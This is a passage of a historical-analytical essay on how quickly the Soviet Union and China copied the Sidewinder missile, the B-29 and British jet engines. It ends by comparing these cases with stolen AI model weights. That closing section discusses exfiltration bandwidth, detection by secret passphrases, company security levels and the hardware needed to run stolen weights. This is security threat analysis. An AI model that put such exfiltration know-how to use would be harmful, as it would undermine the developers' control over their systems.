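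Progress was slower after the first flight. The order seems to have asked for twenty bombers ready for official trials within the two years, but only three flew at the Moscow air show in August 1947. Archive figures quoted by Nuclear Companion list 17 aircraft for 1948, 161 for 1949 and 1,296 by the end of production in 1953. The list probably counts aircraft that the air force had accepted, because it begins in 1948 and several Tu-4s were flying before then. According to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, a history published by Canada's national science museums, the first Tu-4s entered service in 1948, but the bomber was fully operational only in mid-1949, after severe problems at the many factories that made its components.

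### The jet engines

The Soviet Union bought a batch of Nene and Derwent jet engines from Britain in 1947, after the Labour government approved the sale in 1946. It also received technical documentation, according to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500*. Its engineers therefore began with new, working engines and at least some of the paperwork, while Toropov's bureau began with wrecked missiles.

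Soviet factories also had some practice, having already built copies of two German jet engines, the Junkers 004 and the BMW 003. The CIA's declassified report *Aircraft Plant No. 45 in Moscow* mentions Junkers machinery at the plant and boxes marked "Rolls Royce", which the informant assumed held two turbines from England. The RD-45, the Soviet version of the Nene, took its number from the plant.

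The Soviet Derwent, the RD-500, first ran on 31 December 1947, and reference works date the first run of the Soviet Nene to the same year. The MiG-15, the fighter built around the Nene, first flew on 30 December 1947 with an imported engine and joined Soviet air units in 1949. Counting from January 1947, the earliest the engines could have been bought that year, the copies took at most 12 months to reach a first run, and the MiG-15 took 24 to 35 months to enter service.

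Soviet engineers converted the Derwent's dimensions to metric and analysed its materials fairly quickly, but finding a metal for the turbine blades took longer. Rolls-Royce used Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy that resists creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. In a turbine turning 12,000 times a minute, a blade 30 cm from the shaft pulls outwards with nearly 50,000 times its own weight while hot exhaust gas flows over it. If the blade stretches even slightly, its tip can scrape the casing. Soviet metallurgists found an alloy that could stand the heat, but it crept, which limited how long the blades lasted.

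According to a well-known story, Soviet visitors to Rolls-Royce wore soft-soled shoes to pick up metal shavings from the factory floor. The shavings weren't needed, because the Soviet Union soon owned whole engines and could cut up a blade. Either sample would have shown a laboratory what was in the alloy, but not how Rolls-Royce's suppliers melted, forged and heat-treated it. The engineers copying the Sidewinder's detector had much the same difficulty.

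### Comparing the times

The table counts months from the order to copy for the missile and the bomber, and from January 1947 for the engines.

| Stage | K-13, from November 1958 | Tu-4, from June 1945 | British engines, from January 1947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test of a complete copy | 11 (guided launch) | 23 (first flight) | At most 12 (first run) |
| Production | 14 (order to begin) | 20 (first bomber finished) | – |
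| First use by the air force | 23 (first fighter with the missile accepted) | 31–42 (first bombers in service) | 24–35 (MiG-15 in service) |
| Mature version in service | 39 (R-3S accepted) | About 48 (fully operational) | – |

The missile reached its first full test much sooner, in 11 months against 23. Its first launches came after only four months, but they aren't comparable because those missiles had no working guidance.

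The K-13's six-month lead in production is mostly due to comparing different events. Its date is that of an order telling factories to start, while the Tu-4's is that of a finished aircraft. Stalin's 1945 order covered both copying and production, so the bomber never needed a separate production order. The first batch of MiG-21F-13s, the fighters that were to carry the K-13, left the factory in July 1960, 20 months after the decree. If the missile plants delivered their first missiles at about that time, the K-13 and the Tu-4 took equally long.

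By the last stage, the missile was nine months ahead. The R-3S is a fair end point for the comparison because, although the government had raised its requirements along the way, the missile's longer steering time only matched the Sidewinder's.

The K-13 compares better when each project is timed from the arrival of the first foreign example. By that measure, the R-3S took 41 months and the Tu-4 about 59. Stalin waited eleven months before ordering a copy of the B-29, while the Soviet government in 1958 waited two, so half of the missile's 18-month lead came from a quicker decision rather than quicker engineering.

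The K-13 was copied faster than the bomber, but by a smaller margin than legend has it. It probably took longer to copy than the jet engines, for which Soviet engineers had intact samples and documents.

### Why fewer parts saved so little time

The B-29 had about 105,000 parts. About 2,000 pieces of Sidewinder reached Moscow, and because they came from several missiles, the number of different parts was lower. The bomber therefore had well over fifty times as many parts as the missile, but the Tu-4 took only about twice as long as the K-13 to reach its first full test.

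Stalin could add people in proportion to the number of parts. Seventeen organisations sent specialists to examine the Sidewinders, and 900 factories and institutes worked on the Tu-4, which comes to about 117 parts per organisation in each case. The match is partly luck, because the 17 were only the organisations that sent someone to China, and the 2,000 Sidewinder pieces were fragments of several missiles. It still shows roughly how the bomber project kept its schedule. Nine hundred teams could draw and test different parts at the same time, so the total number of parts mattered less than how long the slowest part took.

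The seeker was the slowest part of the missile to copy, and the turbine blades were the slowest part of the engines. The hardest part of the bomber was probably its fire-control system, though its plastics, radar and navigation equipment were also candidates. The B-29's cabin was pressurised, so gunners could not open large windows to aim. They used sights linked to General Electric computers, which worked out where the guns had to point and moved them by remote control. Soviet industry did not make many of the system's switches and small parts.

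Each substitution could also force others in an aircraft as large as the bomber. Soviet mills made aluminium sheet in metric thicknesses. If the nearest Soviet sheets to a panel a sixteenth of an inch (1.59 mm) thick were 1.5 and 1.8 mm, an engineer had to choose between a panel 6 percent thinner, which might be too weak, and one 13 percent thicker and heavier. He then had to check that the rivets and neighbouring panels still fitted. Tupolev's engineers made this choice for each aluminium part and kept the aircraft within one percent of its planned weight.

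Extra weight mattered less in the missile than in a bomber or jet engine. The R-3S was about 8 percent heavier than the Sidewinder, but the extra 5 kg slowed it only slightly. A MiG could lift it easily, and no other part of the aircraft depended closely on the missile's weight.

A failed test also did less harm with the K-13 than with the bomber. When a K-13 failed, OKB-134 lost a missile that the test would have destroyed anyway, and the pilot flew home. Czechoslovak planners' figures put a missile in series production at about a year of one worker's time, though the first hand-built ones must have taken far more. An engine could fail on a test bench without hurting anyone. But a Tu-4 carried a crew, and its Soviet engines suffered from fires in their induction systems. Only 17 Tu-4s were built in 1948, so a crash would have meant losing about three weeks of production as well as lives.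 Twenty Tu-4s took part in the official trials, because the air force needed to learn how each of the main systems behaved before it could trust the aircraft.

### The same missile in other factories

Other countries also built the K-13, so their speed in copying the same missile can be compared. Useful dates are available only for Czechoslovakia and China. Romania also built the missile under licence, as the A-91.

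| Country | Starting point | Milestone | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | November 1958, with parts of several Sidewinders | R-3S accepted, March 1962 | 39 |
| Czechoslovakia | August 1960, by a licence agreement with Moscow | First deliveries planned for 1965 | 52–64 |
| China | May 1961, with Soviet documents and sample missiles | PL-2 certified, November 1967 | 78 |

Both countries that received the Soviet documents took longer than the Soviet engineers, who had no documents to work from. The milestones differ, and the Czechoslovak date is only a planned one, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that factories need much more than drawings.

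Czechoslovakia had a strong engineering industry, and the final supplier was Adamovské strojírny in Adamov, but its first test missiles all missed. One possible reason is that the seeker and steering section had to be adjusted together, a skill that is hard to write down, but the faults may have been elsewhere.

The Czechoslovak timetable may also reflect a lack of urgency. The air force planned to buy 3,440 missiles between 1965 and 1970, at 171,000 crowns each. That was fewer than 600 a year, although the planners had considered a factory making 4,000. Czechoslovakia could buy the same missile from the Soviet Union in the meantime, so a slow start did not leave its fighters unarmed.

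China had more reason to hurry, because the alliance was breaking up and Moscow might stop selling it weapons. It had already tried to copy the Sidewinder itself in 1958 and failed. The best account of individual batches is *Chinese Air-To-Air missiles, History, Performance & Discussion*, a post on the forum of a video game, War Thunder. Its author lists Chinese books and articles as sources, and its main dates agree with those of more formal histories:

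- China completed its first batch of 18 missiles in November 1966.
- It fired 19 in March 1967 and 22 in May, and both series went well.
- The missile received state certification in November 1967.
- Series production began in August 1970, and the missile became the PL-2.

China took five and a half years to make the first batch, but only about a year more to test and certify the missile, so the main problem was learning to manufacture it. Work on the copy seems to have started only in 1962, and by another account the missile technology arrived that year as part of a deal for MiG-21s. Counting from 1962 would shorten China's time by up to a year and a half, but it would still be much slower than the Soviet Union.

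### Did the Soviet withdrawal delay China?

Moscow had already recalled its experts when the K-13 documents arrived, so Chinese factories had to interpret the documents without Soviet help. This must have slowed the work somewhat, but two comparisons suggest that it was not the main cause of the delay.

China began copying an earlier Soviet missile, the K-5, in 1958, while the Soviet advisers were still there. The copy, the PL-1, entered service six years later, in 1964. According to the War Thunder post, China delivered 66 fighters to carry it, and all of them had to go back to the factory because they did not meet requirements. The PL-2 took six and a half years from documents to certification, with no advisers at any stage. The PL-1 project had advisers for only its first two years, so the comparison is imperfect, but their help clearly did not make the project quick.

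Czechoslovakia's plan gives a rough upper limit on how much the withdrawal of Soviet advisers delayed China's missile. The plan allowed 52 to 64 months, and China took 78 to certify its missile, a difference of 14 to 26 months. That difference also includes the effects of China's weaker industry and any other disadvantages it had. On these figures, the withdrawal alone can hardly have delayed the missile by more than a year or two, and probably delayed it by less. This estimate treats the withdrawal as separate from China's industrial weakness, but the withdrawal made that weakness worse because the experts left behind unfinished factories as well as unfinished weapons.

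The Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society, began in 1966, when most of the wait for the first batch was over. China still tested and certified the PL-2 in 1967, but the upheaval explains why it then needed another 33 months to start series production.

### What made the K-13 quick

The bomber had stronger political backing and better samples than the missile, so these usual explanations for a fast copy don't explain why the missile was quicker. Stalin personally set Tupolev's deadline, and Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, enforced it. Tupolev had already spent years as a prisoner on absurd charges of selling an aircraft design to Germany. Toropov had a government decree, but some officials tried to cancel his project within a year. Tupolev also had three complete aircraft that could fly. Toropov had several wrecks,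 which were better than one, but no complete missile.

The Sidewinder's small size helped the bureau copy it, mainly because the bureau could test it often and cheaply. Being able to see how the missile worked also helped, but only with the mechanical parts.

Earlier Soviet work was probably more important than either. Besides building the K-5, Soviet engineers had been working since 1955 on the K-8 (also called the R-8), a much larger missile with a choice of radar or heat-seeking guidance. Bisnovat's bureau was too busy with the K-8 to copy the Sidewinder. Histories link the design office that developed the K-8's infrared seeker, and the institute that developed the K-13's, to an organisation later called Geofizika, so some of the same people may have worked on both seekers.

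Because of that experience, the designers of the K-13's seeker did not have to learn from scratch how a heat-seeking missile finds its target, but they had to make the seeker work with much less heat. A later version of the K-8 was 280 mm across, compared with 127 mm for the K-13, so its nose had room for a mirror with up to nearly five times the area, which would collect that much more heat.

The government also saved time by accepting substitutes. OKB-134 could use a Soviet propellant and seeker, whereas Stalin had ordered Tupolev to copy the B-29 down to the smallest detail. When suppliers offered their own versions of parts, Tupolev insisted that they copy the American ones, partly because one change could require others and partly because Beria might have seen a change as treason.

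Tupolev got permission for a few exceptions, and one of them probably kept the project on schedule. Instead of copying the B-29's notoriously troublesome Wright R-3350 engine, he used the Soviet 2,300-horsepower ASh-73TK, which was available because Soviet industry had built Wright engines under licence for years and had developed a suitable engine of its own. Copying the American engine would have given the Tu-4 a part that was slow to reproduce, like the K-13's seeker or the jet engine's turbine blades. He also replaced the American machine guns with 23 mm cannon.

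Copying probably saved a little under two years. The R-3S took 39 months from the start of work to service, while two other Soviet missiles of the period, the K-5 and K-8, each took about five years. This estimate may be too high, because the K-8 was bigger and needed two kinds of seeker, and the K-5 was the first of its kind.

The radar-guided version of the K-13, the R-3R, provides another comparison. The Soviet government ordered it in the early 1960s, and in October 1962 set the end of 1963 as the date for official tests. The engineers already had the missile's body, motor and steering, but no American radar seeker to examine. The R-3R entered service only in 1966 or 1967, after a wait of at least four years for what was mostly a new seeker and fuse. Problems with the fighter's radar caused some of that delay, so the lack of an American sample was only part of the reason.

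## Did copying the Sidewinder teach its copiers to design their own missiles?

Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later a senior engineer at Vympel (the new name for OKB-134), thought it had, and described the Sidewinder as "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". Soviet industry eventually designed a short-range missile, the R-73, that Western pilots thought better than their own. But Soviet industry also kept copying newer Sidewinders until the mid-1970s. China copied the same missile and depended on foreign designs for about half a century.

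### What Sokolovskiy meant by a university

Many popular histories repeat the remark, but they tend to leave out when and where Sokolovskiy made it, and the English versions differ. *The almost unbelievable true story of the Sidewinder missile* (2021), a Popular Mechanics article reposted on a rocketry forum, says the Sidewinder changed the engineers' approach to the "production" of missiles. *History, Design & Performance of All Russian Air-to-Air Missiles*, a post on the War Thunder forum, refers to a course in missile design. The difference matters because engineers can learn to build missiles well without learning to design them. The Russian original may not have separated the two, since *raketostroenie*, the Russian word for rocket-building, can cover both.

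The forum post is also wrong that Sokolovskiy headed the bureau when the Sidewinder arrived; Toropov did. Sokolovskiy was looking back from a later career at Vympel, where he and a colleague wrote a short history of their country's air-to-air missiles (Sokolovskii and Smol'skii, in *Main ways of development for air-to air missile weapon*). A senior Russian designer had little reason to exaggerate a debt to an American missile, so his opinion deserves some weight. But he could not know what the bureau would have learned by finishing its own missile, the K-7.

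The remark does not list the lessons. *R-3S*, an article on the military history site valka.cz, emphasizes how compact the American missile was compared with Soviet ones. The Popular Mechanics article singles out the gyroscope, which was smaller and more refined than any that Soviet industry had. The table compares four likely lessons with earlier and later Soviet work.

| Lesson | Before the Sidewinder | In later Soviet missiles |
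|---|---|---|
| Dense layout | The K-5 was small, but OKB-134's own experimental missiles were bulky | The R-60 weighed about 44 kg, against 75 kg for the R-3S |
| Separable sections | The K-8 could already take a radar or a heat-seeking head | The R-13M had a new seeker, fuse, warhead and motor in much the same body |
| Rollerons | Unknown in Soviet missiles | The R-60 had them, but the R-73 did not |
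| Steering without an autopilot | Soviet designers thought of a missile as a small aircraft under outside control | The K-13 family kept it, but the R-73 did not |

The rollerons are the most useful evidence of the four. Several teams could independently decide to pack a missile tightly, but a notched wheel that spins in the airstream is too odd an idea for a second team to think of independently. When rollerons appear on a missile from another Soviet bureau, the idea almost certainly came from the Sidewinder.

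### A second round of copying

On 28 November 1967, nine years to the day after the decree to copy the AIM-9B, the Soviet government began work on the R-13M. By then, Soviet specialists had examined US Navy AIM-9D Sidewinders captured in Vietnam. According to Smithsonian magazine, the AIM-9D's nitrogen-cooled seeker outperformed the Sidewinders that the US Air Force used.

Cooling a lead sulphide detector reduces its electrical noise and raises the longest wavelength it can detect from about 3 micrometres to about 4. Metal radiates most strongly at 3 micrometres when it is at 970 kelvin and at 4 micrometres when it is at 725 kelvin, so a cooled seeker can follow a cooler, fainter target. The R-13M's seeker, the Iney-70, came from the Arsenal design bureau in Kiev and also had a cooled lead sulphide detector. Its gas supply was in the launcher on the aircraft. US Navy fighters also carried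 the nitrogen bottle in the launcher, so a missile recovered after firing would have come without it. Soviet engineers must either have found a launcher on a crashed fighter or designed the gas supply themselves.

The other changes also followed the American development of the Sidewinder. The R-13M had a radio proximity fuse, a warhead that threw out metal rods, a stronger motor and a gas generator that lasted almost three times as long. The seeker could turn 40 degrees off the missile's axis, compared with 25 to 28 for the R-3S, and the aircraft's radar could point it at a target. The pilot could launch at up to 3.7 g. Maximum range rose to 15 km, but the missile still worked poorly against a target flying towards it.

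The air force accepted the R-13M in January 1974. The second project was much slower than the first, which suggests that copying had not taught the engineers how to copy.

| Missile | Order | Acceptance | Months | American sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-3S | November 1958 | March 1962 | 39 | AIM-9B |
| R-3R | October 1962 | September 1967 | 59 | None |
| R-13M | November 1967 | January 1974 | 73 | AIM-9D |

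The comparison is a little unfair to the R-13M. Radar pointed the seeker on the AIM-9G, which followed the AIM-9D, so the engineers may have received a newer sample partway through and changed their plans. The air force also had the R-3S in the meantime, so it could wait. Even so, the Soviets were falling further behind the United States. The R-3S entered service six years after the AIM-9B, and the R-13M about nine years after the AIM-9D.

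Five weeks before the R-13M decree, on 22 October 1967, three men stole another Sidewinder for Moscow from the West German air base at Neuburg an der Donau. They were Manfred Ramminger, an architect working for Soviet intelligence, Josef Linowski, a locksmith, and Wolf-Diethard Knoppe, a Starfighter pilot. They moved the missile in a wheelbarrow to Ramminger's Mercedes. It was too long for the car, so they broke the rear window, let the end stick out and covered it with a carpet. Ramminger then sent it to Moscow as air freight. The evidence for this theft is stronger than for the story of the missile in the MiG, because the police caught the men and a West German court convicted them in 1970.

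The theft of the Neuburg missile probably contributed little to the R-13M. West German fighters carried the AIM-9B, which Soviet factories had been copying since 1960, while the R-13M followed the AIM-9D. But the theft may have given Soviet chemists an unfired missile. If its motor and gas generator were still loaded, they could analyse the American fuels directly, which they could not do with the wrecks from the Taiwan Strait.

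The final version, the R-13M1, entered service around 1976 with front fins like those of the AIM-9J, an American missile built from 1972. According to *Raytheon (Philco/General Electric) AAM-N-7/GAR-8/AIM-9 Sidewinder*, the new fins, together with more powerful actuators (the devices that move the fins), doubled the AIM-9J's turning ability in a single plane. By one account, without a date or a named thief, Soviet engineers got the shape from an AIM-9J stolen in South Korea. They could have copied the outline from any clear photograph, but the actuators were harder to copy and aren't visible in photographs.

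### A radar-guided missile with no American sample

The R-3R gives some idea of what OKB-134 could add to the Sidewinder without American help. It used semi-active radar homing, in which the fighter's radar illuminates the target and the missile steers towards the reflection. Unlike the older K-5, it did not have to stay inside the radar beam, though the pilot still had to keep his radar on the target.

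The institute NII-648 designed the seeker, and another, NII-339, designed the new fighter radar, the Sapfir-21. The designers had made five sets of seekers by 1961 and began matching them with the radar. The missile's first unguided launches took place in 1963, the year the government expected it to be ready for official tests.

Two problems delayed the radar-guided K-13. Earlier Soviet radar seekers had been used in missiles that did not roll, but the K-13's rollerons only slowed its roll, so the designers needed a seeker that could home while the missile turned about its axis. The aircraft's radar was not ready either. Mikoyan's engineers, who designed the MiG-21, thought the radar should first have flown in a two-seat Yak-25, where a specialist could adjust it in the air. In the trials, launches of two instrumented missiles and one live missile failed, and the designers went back to work.

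The joint trials ended in 1966 and the air force accepted the missile in September 1967, which is probably why the War Thunder post gives 1966 and other accounts give 1967. In the meantime, Soviet factories built the MiG-21PFM with the RS-2US, a beam-riding missile from the 1950s, because the Soviets had no American radar missile to copy and their own was late.

The finished R-3R was at least 30 cm longer than the R-3S, and more than 60 cm longer by some published lengths. The American company Motorola had fitted a radar seeker into a Sidewinder, the AIM-9C, without making it any longer. Soviet engineers had evidently learned to pack a missile tightly when they had an American one to copy, but could not yet do it as well with their own electronics. However, the AIM-9C worked with only one type of fighter and the Americans built about a thousand, whereas the R-3R became standard equipment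 on the later MiG-21s.

OKB-134 made more progress with larger missiles. At the end of the 1960s its engineers built the K-25, a copy of the American radar-guided AIM-7 Sparrow, from a missile captured in Vietnam. The government compared the copy with the bureau's own K-23 and chose the K-23, which entered service in 1974 as the R-23. By then Soviet officials trusted a domestic design enough to reject a copy of an American missile, at least in that class.

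### The R-60 and the R-73

The R-60 entered service at almost the same time as the R-13M but had a different role. It weighed about half as much, so a fighter could carry more of them, and pilots could fire it from as close as about 300 metres and in much harder turns. In exchange, its designers accepted a warhead of only about 3 kg. No American missile offered the same combination.

The R-60 came from Matus Bisnovat's bureau, later called Molniya, which had been too busy to copy the Sidewinder in 1958. The rollerons on the R-60's tail show that Bisnovat's engineers had studied the K-13 or the Sidewinder closely, but they had not done the copying that Sokolovskiy called a "university".

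The R-60 replaced the K-13 family slowly. In a discussion under the article *R-3S*, a Czechoslovak contributor recalls that Soviet advisers said the MiG-23MF could not carry the R-60. For about three years the aircraft flew with two R-13s and two R-23s. Czechoslovak airmen learned around 1982 that it could carry the R-60.

Molniya also began the R-73, as a replacement for the R-60. When the government moved Molniya to work on the Buran space shuttle, Vympel took over and finished the missile, which entered service in the mid-1980s. The R-73 combined three features:

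- Its seeker could lock on to a target 45 degrees to the side of the aircraft's nose.
- The pilot could point the seeker with a sight on his helmet, by looking at the target.
- Vanes in the rocket's exhaust turned the missile sharply just after launch, when it was too slow for its fins to do much.

A pilot with a missile like the R-3S had to point his aircraft almost directly at the target before firing. If the target was 45 degrees off the nose, a fighter turning at 15 degrees per second needed three seconds to line up, while a pilot with an R-73 could fire without waiting for the turn.

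Western air forces could examine the R-73 closely after October 1990, when a reunified Germany inherited 24 East German MiG-29s and their missiles. German evaluators concluded that they had underrated the missile, which was more agile than the latest Sidewinder and better at finding and tracking targets. Johann Köck, who commanded the German MiG-29 squadron, thought he was very hard to beat within about ten nautical miles. His complaints were about the aircraft, especially its radar and small fuel load. American F-16 pilots who flew practice fights against the squadron in the 1990s also rated the missile and helmet sight as the main danger at close range.

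These judgements need some caution, because nobody fires in a practice fight. The pilots measured how quickly each side got a shot, not how often the missile would have hit. They were also rating the missile together with the helmet sight and an agile fighter. But Western designers then also adopted steering by exhaust. Germany led the development of IRIS-T, which uses it, and Smithsonian magazine describes movable vanes in the exhaust of the AIM-9X, the Sidewinder of the 2000s. The Soviet Union was almost twenty years ahead on this feature.

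The R-73's designers also abandoned much of what Soviet engineers had learned from the Sidewinder. They used ailerons instead of rollerons and added airflow sensors, because a missile that turns so violently needs active control. The seeker is better evidence of learning from copying, since it came from Arsenal in Kiev, which had worked on the cooled seeker of the R-13M a decade earlier. Some of the skill behind the R-73 therefore probably did come from copying, though from copying the AIM-9D rather than the missile that landed in China.

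Russia has since gained little from this lead. According to TWZ's *Russia Developing First Brand-New Short-Range Air-To-Air Missile*, Vympel is now responsible for almost all Russian air-to-air missiles, and the short-range missile it has been working on would be the country's first new one since the end of the Cold War.

### China after the PL-2

China started from the same missile but moved much more slowly. After the PL-2, whose series production began only in 1970, Chinese engineers worked on several successors at once.

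| Missile | Starting point | Work began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-5 | PL-2 | 1966 | Small-scale production of the PL-5B from 1987 |
| PL-3 | Chinese design, meant as a large improvement on the PL-2 | By 1968 | Certification in 1980, cancellation in 1983 |
| PL-6 | PL-5B | 1975 | Ready for flight tests in 1979, cancellation in 1983 |
| PL-2B | American AIM-9E | 1976 | Mass production from 1981 to 1986 |
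| PL-7 | French R.550 Magic | By 1983 | Took the place of the PL-6 |

The missile that followed an American design reached mass production in five years. The PL-5B took 21 years to reach even small-scale production. The PL-3 took at least 12 years to be certified, and by then it was only slightly better than the PL-2 and had an unreliable proximity fuse.

In 1983 China cancelled the PL-3, the PL-6 and a radar-guided version of the PL-5. It chose to copy the French Magic instead of finishing the PL-6, and in the same decade it obtained Israel's Python 3, which it built as the PL-8. These decisions were sensible for an air force that needed missiles soon, but Chinese engineers had to stop work on their own designs just as they were reaching the stage where they could learn from flight tests.

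The K-13 influenced Chinese missiles for decades. The PL-5E, which could attack a target from any direction, became available in 1999, 38 years after Moscow sent the K-13's documents. According to a 2018 article in War on the Rocks, China's air force had traditionally bought foreign missiles or copied them, with or without a licence, but was now introducing a variety of Chinese designs. These include the PL-10, a short-range missile that, like the R-73, steers with its exhaust. China's dependence on foreign designs lasted between 50 and 60 years, counting from the missile that lodged in the MiG.

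Western opinion of Chinese missiles has since changed. According to TWZ's *A Guide To China's Increasingly Impressive Air-To-Air Missile Inventory*, observers used to dismiss them as knockoffs but now broadly accept that they keep pace with their rivals. *Waiting in the Wings* (2024), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, describes China's combat aircraft and their weapons as a far greater challenge than twenty years earlier. Neither assessment shows whether decades of copying prepared Chinese engineers for this progress or merely came before it. China's economy grew enormously in the same years, along with its electronics industry, universities and military budget, and that growth may also explain the improvement.

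### Did copying teach, delay or merely accompany?

Copying might have taught the engineers to design their own missiles, or delayed them by replacing their own projects. Their ability might also have come mainly from research that was going on anyway. Each explanation fits part of the record, but cases where they predict different results can help distinguish them.

The comparison between the Soviet Union and China suggests that copying a missile is not enough to teach a country to design its own. Both countries worked from the same American missile, and China also received Soviet documents and samples. The Soviet Union had the R-60 about fifteen years after the battle in the strait, but China had nothing comparable of its own for several decades. The main difference is that Soviet industry already had the K-5, the K-8, specialised seeker institutes and experienced factories when the Sidewinder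 arrived. China had far less to build on, and the Cultural Revolution then disrupted what it had. Because the two countries differed in so many ways, we cannot tell from this comparison which Soviet advantage mattered most.

The comparison between the two Soviet bureaus also favours parallel research. OKB-134 copied the Sidewinder, but the best short-range missiles came from Bisnovat's bureau, which had spent the late 1950s on a missile of its own. It designed the R-60 and began the R-73. Copying may still have helped Bisnovat's engineers. They borrowed the rollerons, and the institutes that supplied seekers and fuses worked for more than one bureau, so lessons from the copy could reach people who had never handled a Sidewinder.

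The strongest case that copying delayed original design comes from OKB-134. In the short-range class, where it had American missiles to follow, the bureau produced one K-13 derivative after another from 1958 to about 1976. It also worked on a more radical successor, the K-14, which never entered service. In the medium-range class, it designed the R-23, which was preferred to a copy of the Sparrow. This suggests that having a good foreign design made the bureau less likely to start afresh. However, the government decided which bureau worked on what, and it may have given the new short-range missiles to Molniya because OKB-134 was busy.

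On balance, the Soviet ability to design missiles came mostly from parallel research and less from copying. Copying gave experienced engineers a few specific ideas that they used for about 25 years, and it probably helped Arsenal learn about cooled seekers. The argument that copying delayed domestic missile design is stronger for China, at least from 1983, when the government dropped Chinese projects and replaced at least one of them with a foreign design.

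Staff lists and the K-7's 1958 test results could change this assessment. If the lists showed that engineers who had worked on the K-13 moved to Bisnovat's bureau or to the seeker institutes before the R-60, the case that copying taught missile design would be stronger. The test results would show how much experience OKB-134 gave up when it stopped work on the K-7, its own missile. The bureau probably lost very little if the K-7 was as unreliable as the accounts suggest, but a good deal if it was close to hitting targets.

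## Are stolen model weights more like the missile, the bomber or the engine?

Stolen weights resemble different machines at different steps. One team could run them on a single server, much as one squadron could hang a missile on its fighters, but serving millions of users would require something closer to the crews, airfields and spare parts behind a bomber. What stays hidden in the weights is most like the metallurgy of a jet engine. None of the three machines is a good guide to making more copies, the step that took up most of the K-13's story.

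| Step | Missile | Bomber | Engine | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking it | A lucky recovery in China, then bargaining | Damaged B-29s landed in the Soviet Union | Moscow bought it openly | Break into a network, or work inside the company |
| Making more of it | 14 months to a production order, with a substitute fuel and seeker | 20 months to the first finished bomber | Up to 12 months to a first run, with blades that wore out sooner | Minutes, without a factory or errors |
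| Operating it | An existing fighter and a few wires | Crews, airfields and spare parts | An aircraft designed around it | One server for a small team, tens of thousands of chips for millions of users |
| Understanding it | Mechanics visible, chemistry hidden | Most parts measurable, electronics hard to reproduce | Shape and alloy visible, metalworking hidden | Architecture and behaviour visible, data and training recipe hidden |
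| Improving it | About two years for a longer steering time | Larger versions never reached production | A stronger version powered the MiG-17 | A short extra round of training |
| Useful life | Decades | Under six years before one served as a target | More than ten years | Months at the frontier, longer for some uses |

### Taking the object

The Soviet Union bought its British engines, and luck played a large part in how it got its first Sidewinder and its B-29s. The nearest parallel to stealing weights is three men's later theft of a Sidewinder from the air base at Neuburg. But a guard could have discovered that theft by counting the missiles, whereas a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

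In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee suggests that a company could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then check for theft by typing the passphrase into any public service it suspects of using the model. This would work only if the thief let outsiders use the stolen copy, which a government would have good reason not to do.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of weights from a leading AI company. In autumn 2026, Alper wrote in the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of any model's weights were known. The report was about Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, who had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to steal weights.

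The closest confirmed case is a break-in at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions in October 2026, the first by a criminal group seeking money. According to Inc. Russia, the company listed model weights and datasets among the compromised data. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, mentions partly built models but links them to the first intrusion. Since Fireworks mostly hosts open models, the weights were probably versions that customers had adapted.

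The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen frontier weights. Four years after the battle, the official American history of the air war over the Taiwan Strait did not mention a captured Sidewinder, though Soviet factories were already building the copy. The companies' defences also seem weaker than the threat calls for. According to a Financial Times story reported in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, security assessments in late 2026 put both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Reuters could not verify this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use their own scale for protecting algorithmic ideas. They describe its third level as useful protection against insiders and organised criminals, and the measures they suggest against the most capable states belong to the two levels above it.

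### Making more of it

Mistral Large 4, released by the French company Mistral in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill about 1.05 terabytes, which a drive writing one gigabyte per second can copy in seventeen and a half minutes. If the owner of the copy then keeps copying every copy, the number doubles with each round. With enough drives, there would be 1,024 copies after ten rounds, which take a little under three hours. By comparison, Czechoslovak planners expected to need more than 4,100 workers to make 4,000 K-13s in a year.

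The copies are also exact, and the thief can confirm this by having a computer reduce each file to a short check number. If the numbers match, the files are the same for all practical purposes. OKB-134 could only measure its parts against the American ones and then fire the missile to see whether the whole thing worked. Its copy wasn't exact either, since the Soviet fuel and seeker were different from the originals.

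The times in the table for the missile, the bomber and the engine are mostly the time factories took to learn to make them. That stage doesn't exist for weights, so neither the K-13's fourteen months nor its 39 months to the R-3S can help forecast how soon a thief could use a stolen model.

File size does matter earlier, when the thief has to get the weights out of the building. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, 1.05 terabytes takes about 23 hours. If the company caps unexplained outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, the transfer takes about twelve days, which gives a security team some chance of noticing. A thief who can walk out with a drive avoids these network limits.

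### Operating it

A weights file does nothing until somebody loads it into accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. To run at a useful speed, the weights have to fit into the chips' own memory. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, a common size for recent ones, the example model's 1,050 gigabytes of weights would fit on six chips (1,050 ÷ 192 = 5.5). A standard server has eight, which would leave 486 gigabytes for the text the model is processing. With older 80-gigabyte chips, the weights alone would take fourteen.

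A thief who is short of chips can round each parameter to half a byte. This shrinks the file to 525 gigabytes, which fits on three of the larger chips, but reduces the model's quality somewhat. The K-13's engineers made a similar compromise when they accepted a weaker propellant.

One server is enough for a small team that wants to plan cyberattacks or search for software flaws. At that scale, stolen weights are very like the missile, since the thief needs only equipment that many organisations already own. If one server could handle 100 conversations at a time (the real figure depends on the model's design and the length of the conversations), a public service with a million simultaneous conversations would need 10,000 servers, or 80,000 accelerators. The Tu-4 is a better comparison for a service of that size, because a single bomber is also of little use without an organisation behind it.

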